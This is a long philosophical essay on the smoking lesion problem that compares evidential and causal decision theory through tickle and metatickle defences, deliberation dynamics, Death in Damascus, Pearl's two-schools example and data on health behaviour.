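P(smoke) appears in neither line. If you refuse to assign it, you can't say that smoking would raise the probability of the lesion from 50% to 95%, because you no longer have the 50%. You can still compare 95% with 5%, and that comparison is why the evidential formula favors abstaining. You can state the full correlation if Rabinowicz and Hájek are right and only part of it if Levi and Spohn are right, but Levi and Spohn haven't shown that the correlation is absent.

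Hájek's two further objections compare you with an observer. First, you usually know more about your own plans than other people do, so it would be odd if they could have a credence about your choice and you could not. Second, suppose you have estimated how likely a certain person is to choose red wine, and then discover that the person is you. On the strong claim, your estimate should disappear. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) agrees that some of the arguments for the claim have the faults Hájek finds, but argues that he overlooks its most plausible version and the best argument for it. That leaves a puzzle about what an agent should do with evidence about her own likely behaviour.

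### The agent's standpoint

Liu and Price answer Hájek by comparing deliberation to updating on new evidence. Until lunchtime, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler was the murderer. She learned something important at lunch and is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. Real people need time to think, so such gaps are common, and a gap during deliberation is not strange.

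The comparison doesn't explain why a decision should differ from any other question under review, so Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look at the weather, not at your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally consider what you have reason to do. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order it. While you are still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. You could consult a phone that predicts your orders from past purchases, but its forecast wouldn't settle what you will have.

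On this basis, Liu and Price think the dispute over whether you can have a credence about an act you are considering is largely verbal. Ramsey leaves no place for such a credence because he treats an intention as something other than a belief, while Joyce allows one because he treats an intention as partly a special kind of belief. Both accept that deciding what to do is different from predicting it from evidence.

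Liu and Price also explain why a person who is deliberating may ignore evidence against her belief about what she will do. They say she has stopped treating her act as something to predict. The fact that her belief will make itself true is not enough to explain this, as their example of a coin shows. Each face carries a sentence reporting that this face has come up. The sentence that ends up showing is always true, yet before the toss you should still take account of evidence that the coin is biased.

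This is a good reason not to decide by forecasting. A woman who reasons "people like me usually smoke, so I suppose I will" has avoided the question of whether to smoke. But she isn't deliberating about whether she has the lesion. That is an ordinary question about her body, and she can consider evidence about it while she decides. Moran's point doesn't show that her decision can't be part of that evidence.

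Ramsey went further, saying in a passage Stern quotes that our present volition is, for us, "irrelevant to any past event", though it can be a sign of the past to other people or to ourselves later. Price similarly held in 1993 that agents treat their free actions as independent of everything except their effects. If Ramsey and Price are right, P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | abstain) are both one half for the person deciding, and the evidential formula recommends smoking. Their claim removes the correlation from her point of view, which refusing to assign a credence to the act does not do.

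While she is deciding, she puts her risk of cancer at 45.5% whichever act she considers. But she already knows that a minute after deciding, she should put it at 85.55% if she chose to smoke and 5.45% if she chose to abstain. She therefore needs a reason to decide by an estimate that she expects to abandon as soon as she has decided.

Suppose that while she is deciding, someone asks her to sell a ticket that pays 100 if she has the lesion. The sale is cancelled if she doesn't smoke. Her credence that she has the lesion, given that she smokes, is one half, so she should consider 50 a fair price. Of the people who sell at that price and then smoke, 95% have to pay 100, so sellers who smoke lose 45 on average. If the lesion influences free decisions too, she will probably lose, even if she insists that she is free and that the statistics describe other people. A causalist can avoid the loss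 by accepting that smoking is evidence of the lesion while denying that this evidence is a reason not to smoke.

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) later proposed a different way to bring the two theories together. He begins with Lewis's view that your credences should normally follow what you know about objective chances. Lewis made an exception for special evidence, such as a crystal ball that shows how a fair coin will land. Ned Hall suggested dropping the exception and saying that in such a case the chance itself is unusual. Price suggests treating causation the same way. If your act would still be evidence for some state when you consider it from your own standpoint as an agent, that state counts as causally dependent on your act.

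The two formulas then always agree. In versions of Newcomb's problem with a seemingly supernatural predictor, Price recommends taking one box, and in more realistic cases he sides with the causalists. In the lesion case, if smoking is no evidence of the lesion from the standpoint of the person deciding, both formulas recommend smoking. If it is still evidence, the lesion depends causally on her choice in Price's sense, and both recommend abstaining. The standard description of the case, in which smoking is still evidence of the lesion when she deliberates but has no influence on cancer, would be inconsistent.

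Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. The view also implies that causal dependence varies with what an agent knows. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a scan showing whether she has the lesion. Before she opens it, the lesion may depend on her choice in Price's sense. Once she has read the result, her choice is no longer evidence about the lesion, so the dependence is gone, although nothing in her body has changed. Price accepts this consequence, but Stern remarks that few causal decision theorists, if any, would.

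## Self-knowledge that makes the choice uninformative

Someone who has read a scan of her own brain learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice. She might be able to get some of the same information without a scan, because if the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can check for the craving before she chooses. Philosophers call such an inner sign a tickle, after a version of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the million is in the closed box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, the number of boxes you take is no further evidence about the money.

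The tickle defence of evidential decision theory applies this idea to smoking. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies promoted the common-cause hypothesis because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. The evidential formula seems to imply that those people should quit. Defenders of the formula reply that a gene would cause smoking by causing a desire to smoke, so a person who feels the desire already has evidence of the gene, and choosing to smoke adds none. If they are right, an evidentialist who believed the hypothesis would keep smoking, as the companies assumed.

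### Noticing the craving

Suppose that 95% of people with the lesion have the craving, and so do 5% of people without it. The craving alone fixes the odds of smoking. Of the people who have it, 90% smoke, and of the people who don't, 10% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking is still worth 10 to everyone. In a population of 20,000, the numbers are:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
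| Craving and lesion | 8,550 | 950 |
| Craving, no lesion | 450 | 50 |
| Lesion, no craving | 50 | 450 |
| Neither | 950 | 8,550 |

Overall, 86% of smokers and 14% of non-smokers have the lesion. Someone who hasn't checked for a craving should therefore put her risk of cancer at 77.5% if she smokes and 13.5% if she abstains. For her, the evidential formula gives abstaining a value of 136.5 and smoking a value of 82.5.

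Suppose she checks and finds that she has the craving. The lesion is present in 95% of people with a craving, whether they smoke (8,550 of 9,000) or not (950 of 1,000). Her risk of cancer is therefore 85.55% whatever she does. Smoking is worth 74.45 and abstaining 64.45, just as for someone who notices at one o'clock that she wants to smoke.

If she finds no craving, her risk is 5.45% whether or not she smokes, and smoking is worth 154.55 while not smoking is worth 144.55. So the evidential formula, like the causal one, favours smoking by exactly 10 for everyone who has checked, because the craving screens off smoking from the lesion.

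### When the lesion also weakens resistance

The defence depends on the lesion having no other route to the choice. Suppose that it also makes a craving harder to resist, so that among people with the craving, 90% of those with the lesion smoke but only 50% of those without it. A person who has noticed her craving starts from a 95% probability of having the lesion. By Bayes' theorem:

P(lesion | craving & smoke) = (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.972

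P(lesion | craving & abstain) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.792

Her risk of cancer is 87.5% if she smokes and 71.5% if she abstains. Smoking is worth 72.5 and abstaining 78.5, so the evidential formula again favours abstaining, though by 6 instead of 54. The craving already gave her most of the evidence that she will get cancer, but resisting it is still evidence that her risk is lower.

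Imperfect screening can be enough to change which act the evidential formula recommends. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives the point at which the recommendation switches in problems of this form. If a and b are the values of the good and bad states and c is the sure gain from the tempting act, the two acts are equally good when the probabilities of the good state given each act differ by c / (a − b). In the smoking case, that difference is ten percentage points. With a 16-point gap, the person with the craving should abstain. If about 67% of people with a craving but no lesion smoked, instead of 50%, the gap would be just under ten points and she should smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the gap has to fall to a tenth of a percentage point, so a tickle would have to screen off the choice almost completely.

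### The metatickle

The standard lesion case mentions no craving, and an evidentialist can't assume that every common cause produces one. Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person always has a substitute, the metatickle, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. In decision theory, beliefs and desires determine a rational choice, so Eells reasoned that the lesion can influence such a choice only by influencing them. He wrote that the common cause causes a person "to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best on a rational evaluation. He also assumed that the person deciding believes this about herself.

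Khan sets out the argument in steps. Let A be the act, C the common cause, S the state that matters (here, cancer), and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If C affects A only through T, then:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not C)

If the agent knows T, she is certain of it, so T can be dropped from the conditions, leaving P(A | C) = P(A | not C). This makes the act independent of the cause, and since independence is symmetrical, P(C | A) = P(C | not A). Smoking is then no evidence of the lesion. It was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so it is no evidence of cancer either.

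The first line could fail even for someone with perfect knowledge of her beliefs and desires, if the lesion affected how she gets from them to a decision. Eells thought a rational agent could ignore this possibility, since training and general genetic make-up would influence her rationality far more than the lesion would. That is plausible for a lesion that produces cravings, but not for one that makes people find one argument about smoking more convincing than another. With that kind of lesion, her choice would be uninformative only if she also knew her own decision rule.

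Complete self-knowledge creates a problem for this argument. If her beliefs, desires and decision rule together guarantee that she will smoke, then P(abstain | T) is zero, so P(lesion | abstain & T) is undefined under the usual definition and cannot equal P(lesion | smoke & T). The argument works only if she knows enough about herself to make her act uninformative but still has some doubt about what she will do.

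Jeffrey's 1981 version drops the common cause. He held that a person chooses based on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when she has all but decided. If she knows which act she prefers, she will learn almost nothing more about the lesion by acting. This reasoning was behind his ratifiability test, in which she evaluates each act using the probabilities she would have after deciding.

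Neither version explains how she gets from her initial opinions to her final ones. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, considers this the most serious gap in the defence. She begins by believing that smoking and the lesion are strongly correlated, so applying the evidential formula immediately starts to move her towards abstaining. The defence therefore depends on whether she learns enough about herself before she settles on abstaining.

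### How deliberation can stall

Skyrms studied this in the early 1980s by treating deliberation as a feedback loop. Your leaning towards an act is evidence about the state of the world. That evidence changes the expected utilities, and these in turn change your leaning. In what Huttegger calls Skyrms's law of motion, the probability that you will choose an act rises while that act has the higher expected utility, falls while it has the lower, and stays the same when the two are equal. The idea is that your current estimate of an act's value is your best guess at your final estimate.

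The result depends on whether the conditional probabilities change during deliberation. If they are rigid, the risks stay at 85.55% and 5.45%, abstaining always looks better, and you become certain that you will abstain. But the metatickle argument implies that the gap between the risks should shrink as you learn about yourself. Eells and Jeffrey both described deliberation as ending when you are nearly certain what you will do. Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap closes continuously as the probability of one act approaches 1.

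Let s be your credence that you will smoke, and suppose that the gap between the two risks is 80.1 × 4s(1 − s) percentage points. This curve is only an illustration, but others with the same general shape give the same kind of result. The gap is 80.1 points when you are undecided (s = 0.5) and zero when you are certain. If you start undecided, abstaining looks much better, so s falls and the gap narrows. When s reaches 0.032, the gap is ten points, the two acts are equally good, and s stops changing.

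This value of s is stable. If s fell, the gap would drop below ten points, smoking would look better and s would rise again. If s rose, abstaining would look better and s would fall. So you remain 96.8% sure that you will abstain, and smoking is still evidence of the lesion. You become certain that you will smoke only if you start out more than 96.8% sure that you will.

Skyrms described the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem as almost sure that one box is right but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Both acts have the same expected utility at this point, so the evidential formula permits either. The causal formula permits only smoking or, in Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes. Even if Eells and Jeffrey are right that the correlation would be gone at the end of deliberation, evidential deliberation may never get that far.

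In 1984 Eells replied with a model in which he rejected the law of motion, kept the assumption about the gap, and added the agent's sense of urgency. Someone who needs to decide avoids indecision as time runs out, and Eells argued that she ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that a person's tendency to rush or procrastinate is not part of her preferences between outcomes, so Eells has replaced evidential decision theory with a different theory. It is also unclear why urgency should favour two boxes. Someone who is 96.8% sure that she will abstain, and who has to stop wavering, might well abstain.

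### A correlation that fades with time

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and changes the other assumption. In Skyrms's model, the correlation disappears only as you become certain of your act. But you could finish learning about yourself while still undecided, or be nearly certain of an act without having learned much. Huttegger therefore makes the two conditional probabilities separate variables, which move towards each other during deliberation, whichever act you are leaning towards. Once they meet, the correlation does not return. Huttegger calls this part of the model the independence dynamics.

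Applied to the lesion case, suppose that each stage of reflection halves the gap between the two risks, and that they approach each other around the average of 45.5%:

| Stage | Risk if you smoke | Risk if you abstain | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.6% | 5.5% | 74.5 | 144.6 |
| 1 | 65.5% | 25.5% | 94.5 | 124.5 |
| 2 | 55.5% | 35.5% | 104.5 | 114.5 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 109.49 | 109.51 |
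| 4 | 48.0% | 43.0% | 112.0 | 107.0 |

For the first three stages you become more inclined to abstain. Soon after the third, the acts are equally good, and an agent in Skyrms's model would stop there. In Huttegger's model the gap keeps closing, so smoking becomes the better act and your credence that you will smoke rises to 1. The same happens in Newcomb's problem, where an agent may lean towards one box for some time before deciding to take both.

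Huttegger defends the change by arguing that equal expected utilities are a poor reason to stop thinking. As long as your act is correlated with the state of the world, you may have more to learn about your own inclinations. Skyrms's point of indecision is also unstable once the correlation can change by itself, because the slightest further weakening makes the second box worth taking.

The result doesn't depend on how fast the two probabilities converge or on where they meet, so it holds for many versions of the model. In the simplest version, the agent ends up giving even odds that the million is in the closed box. Huttegger shows that this happens only because that version requires the two conditional probabilities to add up to 1. Without that requirement, the agent might end up certain that the closed box is empty, but she still takes both boxes. A smoker could likewise finish deliberating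 with any opinion about whether she has the lesion.

Huttegger shows that an evidentialist will reach the causal answer under the independence dynamics, which assumes that reflection makes the correlation fade, as Eells and Jeffrey believed. The model gives no separate reason to think that reflection has this effect on a particular person. If a person thought about smoking for a week and learned nothing new about her inclinations, she would still have a gap of 80.1 points, and the law of motion would lead her to abstain.

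The correlation also has to weaken enough. Reflection must remove about 87.5% of the original gap in the lesion case and 99.875% in Newcomb's problem, the same thresholds as for someone who may or may not be intervening. If reflection removes less than that in Newcomb's problem, evidential deliberation ends in taking one box.

### Problems without a dominant act

Smoking and taking two boxes are both dominant acts, meaning that each is better than its alternative in every state of the world. This helps the metatickle defence more than its supporters first recognised, because once the correlation is gone, a dominant act is best whatever the probabilities of the states. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) presents a case in which no act is dominant.

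You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that it has sold out. You also know that when there is popcorn, and only then, the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. You are so suggestible that you expect to go to the lobby only if this signal influences you, so going would be a strong sign that there is popcorn. Sobel gives no figures, so suppose that getting popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −2, and staying when there is none 0. If you are 99% sure that there is no popcorn, the causal value of going is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.8. If going would make you 99% sure that there is popcorn, the evidential value of going is +9.8.

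An evidentialist therefore leans towards going. As her leaning grows, she becomes more confident that she is responding to the signal, until she is nearly certain that there is popcorn and would think so even if she stayed in her seat. Her act is then no longer evidence of popcorn, as Eells predicted. But she still goes to a counter that she had every reason to think was empty, and she has learned nothing about popcorn in the meantime.

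An evidentialist might answer that she has misread her own inclination, which came from a calculation about popcorn, not from a flash on the screen. If she knows this, her inclination is no evidence of a signal, and her estimate for going should fall to 1%. In Sobel's version, her estimate for staying rises to 99% instead. Either change removes the correlation, but she stays in her seat after the first and goes to the lobby after the second. So the defence has to establish that the two probabilities become equal and also explain what value they share.

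Khan finds the same problem in Huttegger's model. In the case Death in Damascus, Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
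|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Neither act is dominant. If Tereza comes to think that Death's location is independent of her choice, she should stay when the probability that he is going to Aleppo is above 0.45 and flee when it is below. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.99 that he will be in whichever city she chooses. Her probability that he is going to Aleppo is then 0.01 if she stays and 0.99 if she flees. If these two estimates move towards each other at the same speed, they meet at 0.5, and she stays. If she had started with slightly different estimates that added up to less than 0.9, they would have met below 0.45, and she would have fled.

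A causalist who deliberates as Joyce recommends does neither of these things for certain. With the same reliability, she flees with a probability of 0.474, if she has a chance device to decide with. Khan shows that Huttegger's evidentialist could reach this figure only if the estimates took an indirect path and the different parts of deliberation ran at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories in general. It can still reconcile them in the smoking case, where the level at which the two risks meet doesn't matter.

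### How well you need to know yourself

Lewis granted in 1981 that a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, could never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person might be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires, or might be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. Eells himself wrote that a decision theory should apply to less sophisticated agents.

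The second possibility is familiar. A person may know that she has some desire to smoke and find out only from lighting up that it was stronger than she thought. In the example where the craving alone fixes the odds, suppose that people misjudge whether they have it. The actual craving still determines the odds of smoking. For a person who believes that she has the craving, the evidential formula gives:

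| How often people judge their cravings correctly | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she abstains | Act favoured, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 77.5% | 13.5% | Abstaining, by 54.1 |
| 80% | 83.4% | 30.1% | Abstaining, by 43.3 |
| 95% | 85.1% | 59.8% | Abstaining, by 15.3 |
| 99% | 85.5% | 78.9% | Smoking, by 3.4 |
| 100% | 85.6% | 85.6% | Smoking, by 10 |

The evidentialist switches from abstaining to smoking when her introspection is about 98.4% accurate. Below that, abstaining is evidence that she was wrong about her craving, and this news is good enough to outweigh the pleasure of smoking. These figures depend on how strongly the craving affects smoking, but they show that fairly good introspection may not be enough, since an evidentialist who is right about her desires 95% of the time would still abstain.

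An evidentialist can even have a reason not to check for the craving. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets an exercise in which a demon threatens to reveal what is in the closed box before you choose, unless you pay £100,000. An evidentialist should pay, since she would take both boxes whatever she saw. The craving creates the same incentive. If she abstains without checking for it, she expects 136.5. If she checks, she will smoke whatever she finds, so she expects 114.5, the average of 74.45 and 154.55. If the decision to check has nothing to do with the lesion, she should give up as much as 22 to remain ignorant. The tickle defence therefore works for people who can't help noticing their cravings, but an evidentialist who would have to look for hers may choose not to.

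Huttegger first replies to Lewis that causal decision theory is just as demanding. Its followers need credences about everything that might depend causally on their acts, and real people may be unable to form those either. To compare the two theories at their best, it is fair to ask what each recommends to someone who has the information it requires. The second reply comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who pointed out that "if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs". A person might have access to her attitudes without being able to describe them.

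These replies are reasonable if the question is whether evidential decision theory, ideally applied, gives bad advice. They are less useful to someone who knows her self-knowledge is imperfect and cannot improve it before she has to choose. For her, smoking may still be evidence of the lesion, and the two theories still disagree.

### A predictor who knows whether you will follow your inclination

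Even excellent introspection can fail to screen off the act if something you can't observe affects whether you follow the inclination you find. Suppose you notice that you are inclined to take both boxes. One predictor detects only that inclination and is right about it 90% of the time. Another also predicts whether you will follow it, and is right about the final choice 90% of the time even among people who go against their inclination.

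| You feel inclined to take both boxes | Predictor reads only the inclination | Predictor also foresees whether you follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the million if you take one box | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of the million if you take both | 10% | 10% |
| Evidential value of one box | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Evidential value of both | $101,000 | $101,000 |

Knowing your inclination makes your choice uninformative if you face the first predictor, so the evidential formula favours taking both boxes. It makes no difference if you face the second predictor. The values are the same as in the original problem, and an evidentialist takes one box. A lesion that makes cravings harder to resist is a weaker version of the second predictor.

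A similar case persuaded Jeffrey that his ratifiability test does not always work. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each gets four years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. They think so much alike that each treats his own choice as a strong sign of the other's. Confessing is the dominant act, and it passes the test as long as any slip between a prisoner's decision and his act is unrelated to the other prisoner.

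The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the slips are correlated too, so that whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after he has decided to would probably stop the other. If you decide to confess but somehow fail to, the other prisoner has probably failed as well, and you expect one year instead of four. Staying silent is therefore better given either decision, so only silence passes the test. Jeffrey was sure, however, that confessing was still the right choice.

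Sobel finds the variant possible but hard to believe. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, so a slip would have to be caused by something like a stroke or a collision with a truck, and such events are unlikely to happen to both prisoners or to neither. This objection is weaker against the predictor who foresees whether you will follow your inclination, because an inclination is not a final decision, and people often abandon their inclinations for reasons an outsider might detect in advance.

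Huttegger accepts that the reconciliation can fail in such cases. The correlation may survive deliberation if you keep going over the same thoughts without learning anything, or if hidden factors influence your choice. It may also survive if you believe that the predictor knows more about how you decide than you do, a belief Huttegger does not consider obviously irrational.

Huttegger adds that a person with such a belief is in the odd position of being partly an observer of her own behaviour. If her act is still evidence of the lesion after she has learned everything she can about her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts as correct, she must think that something else is helping to determine what she does. A person acts with integrity, in Huttegger's sense, if her choice depends only on those three things. Huttegger regards such choices as the most natural subject for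 decision theory, and claims only that the two theories agree about Newcomb's problem when people choose with integrity.

This claim is more modest than Ramsey's, which is that a present choice is never evidence about the past for the person making it. It also doesn't settle the disputed cases. An evidentialist who suspects that the lesion affects her in ways she can't detect has no reason to treat her choice as uninformative, and she should abstain if the remaining gap is more than ten points. A causalist with the same suspicion also lacks integrity in Huttegger's sense, but she smokes anyway. Huttegger remarks that she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons, since she doesn't believe that only her reasons move her. She can answer that the case for smoking doesn't depend on that belief, because smoking is better by 10 whatever moves her.

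## Whether figures about other people apply to the person deciding

The figures in the lesion case describe 20,000 other people. If you smoke, you can treat the smokers' cancer rate as your own risk only if you are exchangeable with those smokers, meaning that you are like them in every respect relevant to the data. Even if you notice nothing about yourself, such as a craving, you may differ from the people in the records in how you decide, because you are thinking about the correlation between smoking and cancer and they may never have heard of it.

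### Which people are you like?

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) uses the example of a headache to work out when other people's results apply to you. You are deciding whether to take aspirin, and you have the recovery times of many people who took it and many who didn't. A group is exchangeable if your probabilities for its members' results would stay the same however you shuffled their names. To use both sets of results, you must consider yourself exchangeable with the people who took aspirin if you take it, and with those who didn't if you don't.

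Whether you can treat the people in the data as interchangeable depends on what you know about them. If evening headaches last longer than morning ones, you can still do so when you don't know who had which, but not when you do. You may also differ from the people studied. A trial on men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches may not apply to a woman of 20 with a severe one. There is often more than one suitable comparison group. Your own past headaches could give a different forecast from other people's, so Dawid denies that there is one objective probability to discover. A woman who has smoked daily for ten years could likewise consult her own record, which would already be evidence that she has the lesion. One more cigarette would add little to that evidence.

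Data about people who chose for themselves are also subject to selection bias. Suppose people mostly took aspirin for evening headaches. Dawid points out that you can't then be exchangeable with both those who took it and those who didn't, because the two groups would have differed even if everyone had taken aspirin. The same is true of smokers and non-smokers in the lesion case. If all 20,000 people had abstained, 85.55% of those who actually smoked and 5.45% of those who didn't would still have got cancer.

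An evidentialist can reply that she doesn't have to resemble both groups at once. If she smokes, she is probably like the smokers, and if she abstains, she is probably like the non-smokers. This reply fails in the headache case because she can look at the clock to see whether it is evening. She has no similar way to check whether she has the lesion.

### Pearl's two schools

Pearl devised an example in which people's own choices mislead them. Researchers assign 200 students at random to two schools, 100 to each. Another 200 choose for themselves, and 100 pick each school. All those who chose fail the final exam, while half of those assigned to each school pass.

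This is strange but possible. Suppose school A neglects mathematics, school B neglects history, and the exam requires both. Students who choose the school that suits their strengths never work on their weaker subject. Random assignment would send half of them to the school that teaches it.

Now consider Joe, who is about to choose A. If he is like the others who chose A, he will fail. To find out what would happen to him at B, look at the 100 students whom the researchers sent there. About half would have chosen B anyway, and the students who chose B all failed. That accounts for all 50 failures, so the 50 who would have chosen A must all have passed. The same reasoning applies to school A:

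| Students assigned at random | Sent to A | Sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen A | 50, all fail | 50, all pass |
| Would have chosen B | 50, all pass | 50, all fail |

Joe should therefore switch to B. But then he will have chosen B, and everyone who chose B failed and would have passed at A. He seems bound to regret either choice, and tossing a coin seems to be the only way to avoid this.

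Pearl answers that the failure rate among students who chose a school no longer applies to a student who takes the results into account, because he is choosing in a different way. The students in the data compared the schools with their own goals and talents, and they didn't know the results.

The figures may not apply to a student who takes them seriously, but suppose Joe dismisses them because he thinks he is special and knows how to handle exams. If the other students thought the same about themselves, his confidence makes him exactly like them, so the figures apply to him and he will fail. Pearl doesn't regard this as a paradox, because Joe isn't torn between the schools. Other people can see what will happen to him, but he doesn't believe it.

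Pearl advises Joe to switch if he was simply about to choose A. If Joe has already gone through the whole circle of regret, Pearl says nobody knows what he should do, because that experience may have made him unlike anyone in the study.

Dawid distinguishes the treatment a person was going to receive from the treatment they get, which makes it clearer where the circle goes wrong. Among the students who chose freely, the two were always the same. If Joe leans towards A and then goes to B, he belongs with the students who would have chosen A but were sent to B, all of whom passed. Changing his mind doesn't turn him into someone who leaned towards B from the start. This assumes that switching after reflection has the same effect as being sent there by the researchers, which is plausible if the benefit comes from studying a weak subject.

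*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar case with two slot machines. Gamblers win 15% of the time on the machine they choose and 30% on a machine assigned to them. If half of them are drawn to each machine, they must win 45% of the time on the machine they are not drawn to, because 30% is the average of 15% and 45%. A learning program that only compares the machines rates them equally and keeps winning less than it could. One that also records the player's first inclination learns to choose the other machine. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a general decision rule from this idea.

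The same calculation for the lesion gives a different result. The cancer rate would be 45.5% if a random draw decided who smoked, and it is 85.55% among people who choose to smoke. The rate among people who would have abstained but were assigned to smoke must therefore be 5.45%.

| | Follows the first inclination | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Student passes the exam | 0% | 100% |
| Gambler wins | 15% | 45% |
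| Person inclined to smoke gets cancer | 85.55% | 85.55% |
| Person inclined to abstain gets cancer | 5.45% | 5.45% |

Joe and the gambler do better by going against their inclination. But someone inclined to smoke gains nothing by abstaining, as long as the people in the records simply followed the same inclination she notices in herself.

### People who know about the correlation

Suppose the recorded smokers and non-smokers had never heard of the correlation and smoked if they felt like it. You and many others have heard of it, and the others all now abstain whether or not they feel like smoking. Half of these informed people have the lesion, so 45.5% of them will get cancer. If you abstain for the same reason and expect the recorded non-smokers' risk of 5.45%, you give up the pleasure of smoking and underestimate your risk by 40 percentage points.

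A new survey might not reveal the mistake. If half the population knew about the correlation and abstained, the cancer rate would be 32.15% among all non-smokers and still 85.55% among smokers. The correlation would look strong even though abstaining for this reason would not be a sign of good health.

However, learning about a correlation doesn't always weaken it. Suppose the lesion makes the warning easier to ignore, so that 80% of informed people with the lesion still smoke, but only 1% of those without it do. The cancer rates are then 88.9% for informed smokers and 16.0% for informed non-smokers. The old figures were wrong for both groups, but an evidentialist would still abstain.

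Real health advice can strengthen a correlation too. Oster (2019), in *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors*, studied vitamin E supplements, which became popular after two studies in 1993 linked them to less heart disease. In a long-running survey of American nurses, those who took vitamin E before 1993 were 10% less likely to die in the next two years. The figure rose to 25% after those studies. In 2004 a review of randomised trials suggested that the supplements didn't help and might even raise mortality, and the figure fell back to about 10% in later surveys.

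Oster found that the kind of people taking vitamin E had changed, though the vitamin itself presumably hadn't. In a national survey, users were 0.7 percentage points less likely to smoke than other people before 1993, 4 points less likely between 1993 and 2004, and 1.6 points less likely afterwards. The advice had attracted people who already looked after themselves. Adjusting for smoking, diseases and other recorded differences barely altered the pattern in mortality, so much of the selection must have involved things the surveys didn't measure. Oster's interpretation assumes that vitamin E affects everyone equally. If it doesn't, the vitamin's effects could explain some of the change in that pattern.

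Evidence on smoking suggests that knowing the dangers has not removed the influence of genes. *Cohort Effects in the Genetic Influence on Smoking* (Domingue, Conley and colleagues, 2016) compared Americans born at different times and found that this influence grew as the harm became better known. *Interplay between heritability of smoking and environmental conditions* (Vink and Boomsma, 2011) found that smoking among young Dutch twins fell from 40–51% in the mid-1990s to 22–23% in 2009–2010, while heritability, the share of the differences in smoking that genes account for, stayed the same. Neither study shows that the genes involved also cause cancer, but both count against assuming that people who know about a risk are free of whatever inclined earlier smokers to smoke.

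### The evidential reply

An evidentialist can accept this. Evidential decision theory tells you to use probabilities conditional on everything you know, so if informed people differ from the people in the records, you should use the informed people's rates. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls an evidentialist naive if she takes the frequencies in a study as her own probabilities without asking what else could explain them. A sophisticated evidentialist first accounts for anything she knows that would explain the correlation.

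The lesion case, however, includes nothing that distinguishes you from other people. We can also stipulate that the correlation holds among people who know about it, as one contributor to *The Smoking Lesion* did, assuming a perfect correlation. Someone replied that you could still be the first to try evidential reasoning, and so the first non-smoker with cancer. That is possible, but nothing in the description makes it likely. Without a reason to think you are different, you are in the same position as the student who is sure that he can handle exams.

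The stipulation has to be very strong. If B is everything you know, then P(lesion | smoke & B) must be 0.95 and P(lesion | abstain & B) must be 0.05. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) imposes a similar condition on Newcomb's problem. Given your choice, nothing else you know must change the probability that the predictor is right, including where you live, whether you have a headache, which arguments you have remembered and which way you are leaning. Few real correlations would hold given so much detail, but a thought experiment can stipulate that one does.

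Causalists can ask how evidentialists justify the probabilities they use. Vassend argues that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. An evidentialist who puts herself in a separate class only because she dislikes the advice to abstain is adopting the causalist's answer. She needs evidence that people who decide as she does get cancer at a different rate, and there may be no records of such people.

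### When everyone decides in the same way

If everyone knows about the correlation, enjoys smoking equally and applies the evidential formula correctly, they will all make the same choice. But smoking can be correlated with the lesion only if some people smoke and others don't. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online essay, concludes that the standard case is ill-posed because the case assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, which can't be true if they are all evidentialists who have decided to abstain.

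If nobody smokes, the cancer rate among non-smokers is 45.5%, and abstaining is worth 104.5. The rate among smokers can't be observed because there are none. If you assume that a lone smoker's risk would be p, smoking is worth 160 − 100p, and abstaining is better only if p is above 55.5%. So a whole population could keep abstaining because everyone believes p is above 55.5% and nobody ever tests that belief. Everyone could also smoke, which is worth 114.5, unless they believed that a lone abstainer's risk would be below 35.5%.

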